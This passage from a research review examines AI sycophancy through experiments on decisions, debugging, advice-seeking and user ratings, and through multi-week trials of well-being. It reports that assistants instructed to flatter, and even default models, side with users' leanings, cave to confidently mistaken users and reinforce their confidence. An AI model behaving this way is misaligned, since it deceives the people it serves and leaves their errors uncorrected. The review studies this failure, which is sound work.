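Correction thus seems to have helped only when people started with a wrong belief. In this experiment, sycophancy mostly left misconceptions in place, although Bo and colleagues write that it can reinforce them. The number puzzle provides better evidence that agreement can make people surer of an error.

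The two assistants also did not differ significantly in how many correct beliefs students ended up with, but they did differ in how strongly students held those beliefs. After adjusting for earlier ratings, students who seldom used chatbots scored about 22 points lower with the sycophantic assistant than with the corrective one. The estimated gap for heavy users was about 4 points, but a sample of 24 students is too small to conclude much about subgroups.

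Correction did not always work. One student believed that the income program could not be overfitting because it used only six pieces of information about each person. The corrective assistant said the program was overfitting, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the assistant unreliable. If people judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them, as the older psychology research suggests, those who most need correction may be the least inclined to accept it.

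A sycophantic assistant can fail to correct a mistaken user even when it is able to produce the right answer. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four different sets of instructions. On ordinary test questions, where the user expressed no view, all four versions got 53% or 54% right. On a different set of questions, about common misconceptions, a simulated user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first ended up correct on 82% of these questions, the default model on 60%, a mildly sycophantic version on 45% and a strongly sycophantic one on 9%. Tests in which the user expresses no opinion are therefore a poor measure of how well a model will serve a user who is confidently mistaken.

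Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of these versions. People's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, 3.6% with the default model, and 7.0% and 9.7% with the two sycophantic versions, so drops in confidence did not become rarer as the assistant became more sycophantic. The questions had no right answers, so it is unclear whether the people who became less sure had good reason to. In a separate task, people revised emails with the assistant's feedback, and the researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

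Users can also pass their errors to an assistant that nobody has told to be agreeable. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people with little chatbot experience to rank items by their usefulness for survival in imagined emergencies. Participants ranked the items alone, discussed their ranking with an unmodified GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The researchers compared each ranking with one made by experts.

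On average, people's first rankings included about two items that the experts had not chosen. Each additional wrong item predicted 0.26 more wrong items in the assistant's advice, so people who began with worse rankings tended to get worse help. When the assistant repeated more of a person's mistakes, that person's final ranking tended to be less accurate. The effect was modest, as repeating all of the mistakes instead of none predicted a final score about 0.09 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

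This is weaker evidence than a comparison between two assistants, because people who made poor rankings may also have explained the problem badly or asked less useful questions. Koyuturk and colleagues also point out that a language model may repeat items simply because they have already appeared in the conversation. The result is much the same, though, because the apparent second opinion partly repeats the user's own.

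People who started badly partly caught up. If two people's first scores differed by 0.10, their final scores differed by about 0.04 on average. Some of this narrowing would have happened anyway, because an unusually poor first attempt is often partly bad luck, but the assistant may also have helped.

Zejian Li, Jiaman Pan and colleagues studied AI-assisted decisions in *Does Sycophancy Change Decisions?* (2026). *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that sycophantic replies significantly shifted people's choices in that study. Naveed and Fain cite the same experiment as evidence that more agreement does not always lead to more trust or better outcomes, and that its effects depend on the task and on how the assistant expresses agreement. A shift in choices is harmful only if people move away from the better option.

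Neither the debugging experiment nor the number puzzle included a group that worked without an assistant, so they cannot show whether a sycophantic assistant is worse than having no assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann did make that comparison.

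## An experiment on thirty kinds of decision, most of them paid

Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who had consulted an AI assistant with people who had not, across 30 kinds of decision. They recruited 1,510 American adults through Prolific in March 2026. Each person made ten of the decisions, which typically took an hour. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the choice could affect real money, because the researchers randomly picked one of each person's tasks at the end and carried out the decision.

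The tasks came from *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025), a study of how strongly people's economic decisions respond to the details of the problem. Enke and colleagues say in an earlier version that leading experts suggested 20 of their experiments, so nobody chose these tasks to make sycophancy look harmful or harmless. Participants estimated a tax bill, split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, decided how many dull counting jobs to do for 25 cents each, and chose whether to cooperate with a stranger who might take advantage of them. Conlon and Schwardmann class seven of the tasks, including the tax bill, as objective, meaning they have a correct answer.

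### From a first leaning to a final choice

One of the tasks is a version of the dictator game, which economists use to study generosity. A participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The money she sends doubles but has a 10% chance of getting lost. After answering two questions to show that she has understood, she says whether she is leaning towards "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount".

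She is then randomly assigned to go straight to her final choice, talk to a baseline assistant or talk to a more sycophantic one. Each participant does at least three tasks under each condition. The chat begins with a pre-written message that summarises the game and states her leaning, and she can edit it before sending. She then talks to the assistant for two and a half to four minutes, with a small bonus if she is more engaged than most. Finally, she chooses an amount from $0 to $3 on a slider. She also rates how sure she is that the best amount for her is within 10 cents of her choice, and how sure she is that it is on her chosen side of $1.50.

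Both assistants used GPT-4o in half the chats and GPT-5.2 in the other half. Both had instructions to be friendly and keep replies to about two sentences. The more sycophantic assistant had one extra instruction, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning" and in their reasons.

Two published conversations show what this instruction could do. In this task, three strangers each decide how much of $3 to put into a fund, which grows by 20% before they share it equally. Both participants were leaning towards contributing little. The baseline assistant told one that holding back was tempting, but it also suggested a moderate contribution and worked out each person's payout in several cases. That participant put in $1.61. The more sycophantic assistant told the other to trust their instincts, and that participant put in nothing.

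### How slanted the assistants were

To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that might come up. In the dictator game, one argument for sending money is that the stranger receives double, and one against is that the money might get lost. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to mark which arguments the assistant had raised in about 10,000 conversations. In a sample of 160, its labels matched those of human raters 79% of the time, while the human raters matched each other 73% of the time.

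Conlon and Schwardmann report that the baseline assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. This is about twice the actual gap, because the regression coefficient it comes from adds two differences. In the dictator game, the first would be how much more often the assistant raised arguments for generosity with people who leaned towards generosity than with people who did not. The second would be the same difference for arguments for keeping the money. The rest of the regression implies that the assistant raised about 40% of the arguments that supported a user's leaning and 26% of those that opposed it, a gap of 14 points. For the more sycophantic assistant, the shares were about 45% and 15%, a gap of 29 points instead of the reported 59.

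Both assistants were still clearly sycophantic. Of the baseline assistant's arguments, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. In all 30 tasks, the baseline assistant also agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticised.

### Closer choices, but not always less certainty

Without a chat, the choices of people who leaned opposite ways were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. After a chat with the baseline assistant, those leaning towards the higher option chose 0.11 standard deviations lower than they would have without it, and those leaning towards the lower option chose 0.10 higher. The gap shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth. If the standard deviation in the dictator game were $1, an effect of this size would narrow the gap from $1.03 to 81 cents.

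The table shows how each assistant changed the results compared with no chat, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Baseline assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in choices between people who leaned opposite ways | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap in their confidence about which side was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors in objective tasks | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the exact choice, objective tasks | +0.16 | +0.17 |
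| Certainty about the exact choice, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

Extra sycophancy removed most of the convergence, but it did not push participants' choices further apart than they would have been with no chat. The change of −0.03 was not significant (p = 0.34; 95% interval about −0.10 to +0.04), so any divergence on average was probably very small.

The more sycophantic assistant did affect people's confidence. In a task like the dictator game, people who leaned towards generosity would be surer after talking to it that the right amount was above $1.50, and people who leaned the other way would be surer that it was below. The two groups' confidence moved apart by 0.12 standard deviations, a clear effect that a study recording only choices would have missed.

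The average for choices also combines different results from the two models. With the extra instruction, GPT-4o still brought choices closer together, by 0.12. GPT-5.2 moved them 0.05 further apart, which was not significantly different from no change (95% interval −0.03 to 0.14), but the difference between the two models was significant. Without the extra instruction, GPT-5.2 brought choices closer together at least as much as GPT-4o did. The newer model may therefore be more useful by default and also better at supporting a user's leaning when told to.

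### How robust the convergence is

Three of the thirty tasks offer only two options, such as cooperating or not. Someone who leans towards cooperating can only keep that choice or switch to the other, so anything that makes people choose more randomly will look like convergence. To avoid this, Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these tasks with ratings of how sure people were about one of the options. This change reduced the overall convergence by about a third, from 0.22 to 0.14, which is still clearly different from zero.

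In most of the other tasks, choices without a chat were far from the ends of the scale, so random changes in either direction would largely cancel out. The convergence was similar in people's first five tasks and their last five, so it is unlikely that the baseline assistant seemed critical only to people who had already used the more flattering one. The researchers had mislabelled the buttons in a task about carbon offsets, but leaving that task out slightly strengthened the result.

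The estimates for 25 of the 30 tasks pointed towards convergence, and ten of these were significant at the lenient 10% level. Only one task, naming a price for two bags of coffee, showed divergence at that level. With 30 tasks, one or two such results would be likely by chance even if the assistant had no effect.

Convergence did not differ significantly between moral and other tasks, or between objective and subjective ones, but the estimates for some types of task are imprecise. In the moral tasks, which include the dictator game, convergence was 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.21 of convergence to 0.07 of divergence. The experiment is therefore good evidence of convergence across all the tasks together, but not in moral decisions alone.

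*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested a similar moral decision with more money at stake. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest received no advice. Neither kind of advice changed the average donation. This is compatible with convergence, because the average could stay the same if generous people gave less and others gave more. The study could not compare convergence with and without advice, because the group without advice did not state a first preference.

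### Does information outweigh flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann think the baseline assistant made people's choices more alike because the useful information it gave outweighed its slant. People who lean one way have often overlooked something on the other side, and even an agreeable assistant may mention it. Users may also discount flattery they expect.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the seven objective tasks, in which people made smaller errors after talking to the baseline assistant than without a chat. Random changes of mind would not have made them more accurate.

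The other 23 tasks are harder to judge. In the dictator game, convergence means that people who leaned towards generosity gave less and people who leaned against it gave more, and there is no standard for judging whether either group improved. The assistant may have told people something they had missed. It may also have given everyone similar advice, so that people with different values made more similar choices.

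For these tasks, people became more certain they had made the best choice for themselves, which Conlon and Schwardmann treat as a sign that the chat was informative. But the more sycophantic assistant raised certainty further, though it gave a more one-sided picture. It also didn't make people more accurate than the baseline assistant did in the objective tasks. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, its reduction in errors was only 0.04 and no longer significant. Reassurance can apparently raise certainty too, so greater certainty is weak evidence of a better decision.

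The content of the baseline conversations offers some further clues:

- Each additional checkable fact in the assistant's messages went with 0.09 standard deviations more convergence.
- In the objective tasks, there was much more convergence (0.60) when the assistant stated the right answer.
- The number of questions the assistant asked was unrelated to convergence, so the effect does not seem to come from prompting people to reflect.
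- Each argument that supported the user's leaning went with 0.32 more divergence, and each opposing argument with 0.24 more convergence.

The last result counts against the idea that opposing arguments are especially influential because people have overlooked them. An opposing argument seems to have had no more influence than a supporting one, and the baseline assistant raised more supporting ones. The arguments alone should therefore have led to divergence, so something else, such as factual information or discounting, must have outweighed them. But these are only correlations. People with firm views, who would have kept to their leaning anyway, may have drawn more supportive replies from the assistant, making supporting arguments look more influential than they were.

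Extra thinking time could also have contributed to the convergence. People with no chat went straight to their decision, while the others spent about three minutes discussing it. Conlon and Schwardmann reject this explanation because the content of the chats affected the results and longer chats did not produce more convergence. But nearly all the chats were about the same length, so comparing them by length is a weak test. The effect of content doesn't rule out an effect of time either. Three minutes of thought might bring choices closer together with either assistant, and the more sycophantic one might then undo most of the effect. A group that spent three minutes writing down its own reasons would help to separate the effect of thinking time from that of the chat.

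The results fairly clearly rule out the explanation that flattery backfired by making people suspicious of their first leaning. If it had, the more sycophantic assistant should have produced more convergence, but it produced less.

### What other researchers expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, whom they reached through the mailing lists of three academic societies. The researchers read a description of the experiment and all 30 tasks. About 85% correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic. 82% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would lead to divergence, and only 10% predicted at least as much convergence as the experiment found.

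Most of those who expected convergence thought that flattery would backfire. Only six of the 249 correctly predicted that a sycophantic assistant would bring choices together even though sycophancy itself pushed them apart.

The researchers surveyed had read the task descriptions and expected sycophancy to matter, which helps to answer the objection that nobody should have expected it to in such tasks. However, the 110 who went on to make predictions for individual tasks expected an average divergence of only 0.08 standard deviations.

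### Whether the market favours more flattery

The experiment used two models, and people may use others that are more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore sent the experiment's 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to other models from OpenAI and other companies. The first version of their paper, from May 2026, covered 54 models, and the October revision covers 102. They found no substantial upward trend in sycophancy over time.

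In the May version, every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The baseline assistant was more sycophantic than 65% of them, and the more sycophantic assistant exceeded them all. The baseline assistant therefore seems fairly typical of the models people use. But this test covers only the first reply to a short message about an economic decision. A model might become more agreeable later in a long conversation, or when it has a lot of information about the user.

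Companies might still add flattery if customers wanted it. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been from 1 to 5, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a future task. The researchers acted on one of these answers for 1% of participants, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The more sycophantic assistant scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment, and people were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

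These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. Participants preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by considerably more, with gaps of 0.18 points, 0.12 points and about 5.5 percentage points. The ratings suggest that companies would gain little by making a moderately sycophantic assistant more so. The experiment did not include a less sycophantic assistant, so the ratings do not show whether people would like one.

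The researchers also checked whether people turn to AI mainly for decisions on which it entrenches their views. Before each of the first nine tasks, they asked participants whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one. Participants were keener to discuss objective and complex tasks than moral ones. The baseline assistant produced the same convergence, about 0.20, whether or not participants had wanted to discuss the task. Convergence was also no weaker among frequent AI users.

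### Short chats about unfamiliar problems

Most participants had probably never considered these exact problems, and may not have held their first leanings very firmly. They usually stood to gain or lose a few dollars, and their choices wouldn't affect a friendship or a career. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects when a decision involves people's identity or self-regard. The chats were also too short to show what happens when someone returns to the same worry for an hour, or every evening.

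The ready-written opening message probably made the assistants more sycophantic than an open question would have, which makes the convergence more impressive. Participants sent it unchanged in about 86% of chats, so the assistant nearly always learned their leaning at the start, in the first person. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier research in which first-person opinions drew more sycophancy than third-person ones. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) similarly found that six models tended to agree more with a position when the wording of the question favoured it.

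But the message also summarized the decision fairly. In the dictator game, it mentioned both the doubling and the risk of losing the money, whichever way the participant leaned. Someone who asks about a quarrel or a business plan decides which facts to include, and the assistant cannot bring up a fact that only the user knows. Researchers could test how much this matters by having people describe a real decision, such as whether to leave a job, in their own words, and comparing their later choices with those of people who had no chat.

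## What users rate highly and what they choose

Extra flattery slightly lowered an assistant's ratings in the experiment on thirty kinds of decision, but in most other experiments people preferred an assistant that agreed with them. The results differ partly because researchers measure preference in different ways. They may have people rate a conversation just after it ends, ask whether they would use the assistant again, or let them try several assistants and choose one. Someone may enjoy a conversation but not want to use the assistant again, or rate two assistants almost equally but always choose the same one.

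The alternative users are offered also matters. People who prefer a sycophantic assistant to one that criticises them may dislike criticism without wanting more flattery than their usual assistant gives them.

### Ratings and the wish to return

In the experiments on personal conflicts, people rated sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than challenging ones. Cheng and colleagues also measured performance trust, the belief that an adviser is capable, and moral trust, the belief that it has integrity. After sycophantic replies, performance trust was 6% to 8% higher and moral trust 6% to 9% higher. People also rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions. The table gives the estimated differences in points on scales from 1 to 7.

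| Rating | Written dilemmas, varying the tone | Written dilemmas, varying the supposed author | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The differences were smallest in the live chats, where Cohen's d was about 0.3 for all four ratings, assuming equal group sizes. That is close to the average preference for agreeable information in older research on selective exposure (d = 0.36). It is about half the size of the effect on how right people felt, so the assistant's verdict changed people's view of themselves more than their view of the assistant.

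Participants do not seem to have knowingly rewarded flattery. They often described the sycophantic assistants as "objective", "fair" or "honest", as one would expect if people take agreement as a sign of good judgement.

These ratings are limited evidence of what people want. Cheng and colleagues recorded what people said they would do, not whether they came back. The alternative was also an assistant that disapproved of the user's conduct, so a dislike of being told off could explain the whole difference. That dislike extends beyond quarrels. According to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), University of Michigan researchers found that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues.

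### A choice between three assistants

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to choose directly between a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI assistant. Each person described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then had three exchanges with each assistant, which they knew only as Model A, B or C. Afterwards, they said which one they would most like to continue talking to.

The sycophantic assistant was the first choice of 273 of the 500 people (54.6%). If people had no preference, about a third would have chosen it. The published test statistic implies that the other 227 people split 125 to 102 between the neutral and challenging assistants. The preference did not depend significantly on the topic or on which assistant people tried first.

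People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say theirs was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than anyone else to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said its advice was the most objective.

A separate experiment by the same team, with 391 people, is consistent with these reasons. People who talked to a sycophantic assistant rated it higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for recognising their strengths (d = 0.73) than others rated a neutral one. The two groups gave about the same ratings for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07).

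At most 125 of the 500 people chose the neutral assistant. If people only wanted to avoid criticism, they should have liked it about as much as the sycophantic one, so they seem to like affirmation as well. However, the researchers had removed validating language from the neutral assistant's replies, which made it less affirming than an ordinary product. The experiment therefore shows that people like some affirmation, but not that they want more than they usually get.

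A first choice also doesn't show how strong a preference is. A person who found all three assistants almost equally good counted as much as one who strongly disliked two of them. Even when people asked about their own lives, 45.4% preferred an assistant that did not take their side.

### Adding flattery to an ordinary assistant

Researchers have to include a default assistant to find out whether people want more flattery than they already get. The Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes such an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of the 438 participants chose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions.

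People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again than people who talked to the challenging one. The default chatbot had similar results to the validating one. If the three groups were of equal size, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.33 between any two of them, so it could have missed a small advantage of the validating chatbot over the default one.

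Naveed and Fain found the same pattern with a wider range of assistants. They asked people to rate the four assistants from their accuracy tests. The accuracy-first version was instructed to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, and to be "direct and respectful, not combative". The mildly sycophantic version was instructed to affirm what was reasonable before gently raising any concerns, and the strongly sycophantic one never to say that the user was wrong.

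On a standard test of replies to people describing social situations and personal views, the accuracy-first version validated the user 50% of the time, the default model 78%, and both sycophantic versions 94%. The two sycophantic versions differed more in how often they accepted the user's framing. The strongly sycophantic version did so in 72% of replies, the mildly sycophantic version in 59%, the default model in 50% and the accuracy-first version in 20%.

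The 200 people in the opinion study each used one of these assistants to discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On scales from 1 to 5, the accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points lower than the default model for respecting people's views, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. It also scored significantly lower than both sycophantic versions for respect and satisfaction.

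Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default model on any of these three ratings. This may be because the default model was already quite sycophantic, or because its average ratings of 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust left little room for improvement.

The accuracy-first version may have lost points for its manner as well as its disagreement. Its instructions were to skip unnecessary praise, keep replies short and point out flawed assumptions even when nobody asked, while both sycophantic versions had instructions to be warm. Naveed and Fain say they cannot separate these two explanations.

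The conflict experiments suggest that tone is not the main reason. When Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from the verdict, a warm, human-like style had no significant overall effect on people's ratings of quality or trust, or on their wish to return, whereas the verdict affected all three. But each participant in that experiment read only one reply about an imaginary quarrel, and a brusque tone may matter more over several exchanges.

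### What people gained from the assistants they liked less

An assistant can be less pleasant but more useful. In Hall and Hart's experiment, people who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which the researchers took as a sign of harder thinking about the problem. The default chatbot resembled the validating one on this measure too.

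However, people can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write more because they are defending themselves. For example, a man who thinks he should wait for his girlfriend to apologise has little left to say if the chatbot agrees. If it asks what he would lose by calling her first, he might reconsider, or he might write three paragraphs about why she is to blame. An experiment would need to record what people did about the problem afterwards to show whether the challenge had led them to reconsider or to defend themselves.

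Naveed and Fain measured outcomes more directly. Besides the opinion discussions, they had 198 other people write two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Each person wrote a draft, asked one of the four assistants for feedback at least twice and then submitted a final version. Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, marked the drafts from 0 to 5 without being given any information about which assistant the writer had used.

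| Version | Discussions in which people changed their opinion rating | Discussions in which their opinion grew stronger | Average improvement in email score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 36.1% | 19.0% | +0.34 |
| Default model | 37.7% | 28.3% | +0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | +0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | +0.24 |

People changed their opinion ratings about equally often with all four assistants. Their opinions strengthened less often with the accuracy-first version, but only about 50 people used each assistant, so this difference could be due to chance.

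The emails also improved by similar amounts. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the other groups' average final scores were within 0.04 points of the default group's, and the 95% intervals make a difference of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their emails, while the others added seven to nine, but the extra words did not noticeably raise their scores.

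The people who gave the accuracy-first version lower ratings therefore did not get measurably better results from it. This is weaker evidence that sycophancy is harmless than it may seem, because the emails were easy. Every assistant was also instructed to help the writer improve and allowed to point out problems, which probably made the sycophantic versions more critical than usual. In the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues, where students had to find mistakes they did not understand, the choice of assistant made a very large difference.

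### When agreement lowers trust

Some experiments have found that people trust a sycophantic assistant less. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half used the standard ChatGPT of the time, and half used a version designed to agree with their answers. Participants gave a first answer, checked it with the assistant and then gave a final one. They had to use the assistant for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

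This design recorded actual use instead of stated intentions. Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 (94%) used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 (58%) with the sycophantic version. The 58% figure may overstate trust in the sycophantic version, because anyone who consulted it and then kept their original answer counted as having followed its advice.

Self-reported trust also fell among users of the sycophantic version, but the fall was significant only among those who saw the correct answer after each question. These users may have lost trust because the assistant was wrong, whatever the reason for its mistakes. But of the 16 people who used the sycophantic version throughout without seeing the correct answers, 15 said its answers were not reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

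The experiment has serious weaknesses. Carro excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, or 41%. Some had not followed the instructions, but others were excluded because the sycophantic version had malfunctioned and put accuracy first. Only one of the two groups could lose participants this way, so the people who remained in each may have differed in more than the assistant they used. Carro also describes the sycophantic version's agreement as highly exaggerated, so these reactions from 2024 are a poor guide to how people would react to a subtler assistant today.

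A better-controlled experiment separated agreement from compliments. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. After asking for the participant's opinion, the assistant either took their side or continued to present both sides. It also either paid compliments or kept to a neutral, professional tone. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed, with 7 the most authentic:

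| | Took the participant's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with people made the assistant seem less authentic to them if it also complimented them, but more authentic if its tone was neutral. People who considered an assistant authentic also tended to trust it more, so Sun and Wang conclude that agreement raises trust when the tone is neutral and lowers it when the assistant also gives compliments.

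In their comments, 26 of the people whose assistant both agreed with them and complimented them expressed scepticism. That is about half of the group, if the four groups were equal in size. One called the assistant's manner "VERY disingenuous". But a man whose assistant agreed in a neutral tone did not think it was programmed to agree, and wrote, "I think I was making good points".

The numerical evidence is weaker. The effect of agreement differed significantly between the two tones (p = 0.033), but the published standard errors suggest that neither the drop of 0.48 nor the rise of 0.38 would be significant by itself. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 out of 7 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. Compliments also had an opposing effect, because they made the assistant seem more like a social being, which was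 associated with greater trust.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in one rating from their experiment on tone. Their estimates imply that sycophancy raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the reply was impersonal, but hardly at all when it sounded like a close friend. The interval for this difference almost reaches zero, and the other ratings showed no such pattern. Still, both experiments suggest that agreement is more convincing when it does not look like an attempt to please.

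### The shape of the preference

The experiments suggest that people like an assistant more as it moves from always finding fault towards offering more praise, but that liking levels off near the amount of praise today's default models give. It may fall when an assistant gushes over everything.

The best-established finding is that people rate sycophantic assistants more highly. They gave lower ratings to assistants that challenged them in the conflict experiments, in Hall and Hart's experiment and in the opinion discussions, and Rathje and colleagues found that they also enjoyed political chats with such assistants less. Much of this is probably dislike of being challenged. Even an assistant that presented both sides of the debate on self-driving cars caused more irritation and fault-finding than one that took the participant's side (d of about 0.4). But when people chose between three assistants,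 most did not pick the neutral one, even though it did not criticise them, which shows that people also like affirmation itself.

There is little sign that people want assistants to be more sycophantic than they are by default. Hall and Hart, Naveed and Fain, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one, and none found a clear gain in ratings.

The evidence that strong flattery puts people off is weaker, and comes mainly from an exaggerated chatbot in a quiz and from ratings of authenticity in a small experiment. In the opinion discussions, the strongly sycophantic assistant, which would never say that a user was wrong, scored about as well as the default model. The purpose of the conversation may matter more than the amount of flattery. Few people care about having their guess at the month of Napoleon's death affirmed, so an assistant that agrees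 with a wrong guess gives them nothing they want. Someone asking about a quarrel may want to feel understood as well as get good advice.

No experiment has tested the full range of sycophancy levels with the same people and the same task, so any estimate of the level at which users stop liking an AI more for being sycophantic is rough. That level probably differs between a question about taxes and one about a broken friendship.

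### Ratings as a measure of quality

Developers use ratings to compare and train models, but ratings can mislead them. Suppose 100 people consult an assistant, 30 of them hold a mistaken belief, and users give 4.4 out of 5 when the assistant agrees with them and 3.8 when it corrects them. An assistant that corrects all 30 averages 4.22, while one that agrees with everybody averages 4.40. A developer going by ratings would choose the second, although it leaves 30 people with their mistaken beliefs.

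If the developer asked again a month later, some of those 30 people would have discovered the mistake. If all of them had, and they now gave the agreeable assistant 2.5, its average would fall to 3.83 and the franker one would have the higher average. Ratings collected at the end of a conversation cannot reflect consequences the user has not yet seen. Sun and Wang cite OpenAI's acknowledgement that aiming for short-term satisfaction made replies from its withdrawn GPT-4o update "overly supportive but disingenuous".

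This pattern of preferences suggests that training on user ratings would push a frank assistant towards agreement but do little to make a typical one more sycophantic. That would fit the finding that default models already resemble deliberately validating ones. It is also less alarming than the idea that users reward ever more flattery.

Models can also receive similar ratings despite differing greatly in reliability. In Naveed and Fain's accuracy test, the strongly sycophantic version gave in to a persistent user far more often than the default model did, yet people rated the two similarly for respect, satisfaction and trust. The ratings came from a different task, so they don't show that people would be equally happy with an assistant they saw giving in to a mistake. But users often fail to notice, as most of the students in the debugging experiment did.

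Specific questions may reveal more about an assistant's quality than asking users whether they were satisfied. People in Hall and Hart's experiment liked the challenging chatbot less but felt they had learned more from it, and answers to specific questions also differed between the two assistants in the debugging experiment. Developers could ask users whether the assistant told them something they had overlooked. They could also compare ratings from conversations in which the user was right with those in which the user was wrong. If an assistant's scores depend heavily on agreeing with people who are mistaken, a high average is a reason for concern.

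## Trials lasting weeks: relationships, advice-seeking and well-being

A rating given at the end of a chat cannot measure the effects of consulting the same assistant several times a week. Small effects could add up, or fade as users get used to the praise. Repeated use could also change things that one chat hardly affects, such as whom users ask for advice, how often they see friends and how lonely they feel.

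Researchers have to measure people several times to tell whether an effect is accumulating or wearing off. If two groups differ by half a point after one week and by a full point after three, the effect is accumulating. If the difference has shrunk to a quarter of a point by the third week, the effect is wearing off.

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues varied sycophancy itself, while other long trials varied related factors, such as how friendly a chatbot was or whether people used AI at all.

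### What people want from AI and from friends

Before the trial, Ibrahim and colleagues ran three shorter studies. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some then rated how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation with someone close to them, and others rated the same for a conversation with an AI. The first group rated emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) as more important than the second group did. Both groups rated practical advice and new perspectives about equally.

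In the second study, 391 people rated the support they got from a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. The sycophantic one scored higher on emotional support and recognition, the two things people mainly wanted from each other, and on making people feel certain about what to do (d = 0.39 for certainty). Neither study compared the assistant with a friend, so they do not show that its support was as good as a friend's.

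In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, then discussed their situation with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. Those who used the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). For example, a man whose assistant has just approved of his plan to quit his job may not feel like explaining it again to his brother, and would then miss his brother's objections.

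But the study measured only expectations. He might call anyway and find the conversation easy. Everyone in the study had also just used an AI, so the neutral assistant may have made the next conversation seem easier by helping people think through both sides.

### Three weeks of advice

The main trial had 1,364 participants, recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a no-AI control group. People with an assistant were asked to have 12 conversations over three weeks, and about 84% completed all 12. The assistants were all based on GPT-4o and had no memory of earlier conversations.

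Participants chose from 16 topics, most of which involved doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers wanted situations where uncritical support could do harm, so the trial may overstate the effect of sycophancy in everyday use.

The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one. A positive d means a higher score in the sycophantic group.

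| Outcome | Status | d |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the assistant for advice, relative to close friends and family | Primary | +0.19 (significant) |
| Feeling understood by other people | Primary | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | Primary | +0.01 |
| Self-rating compared with the average person | Primary | +0.06 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Exploratory | −0.20 (significant) |
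| Time spent with others | Not primary | −0.03 |

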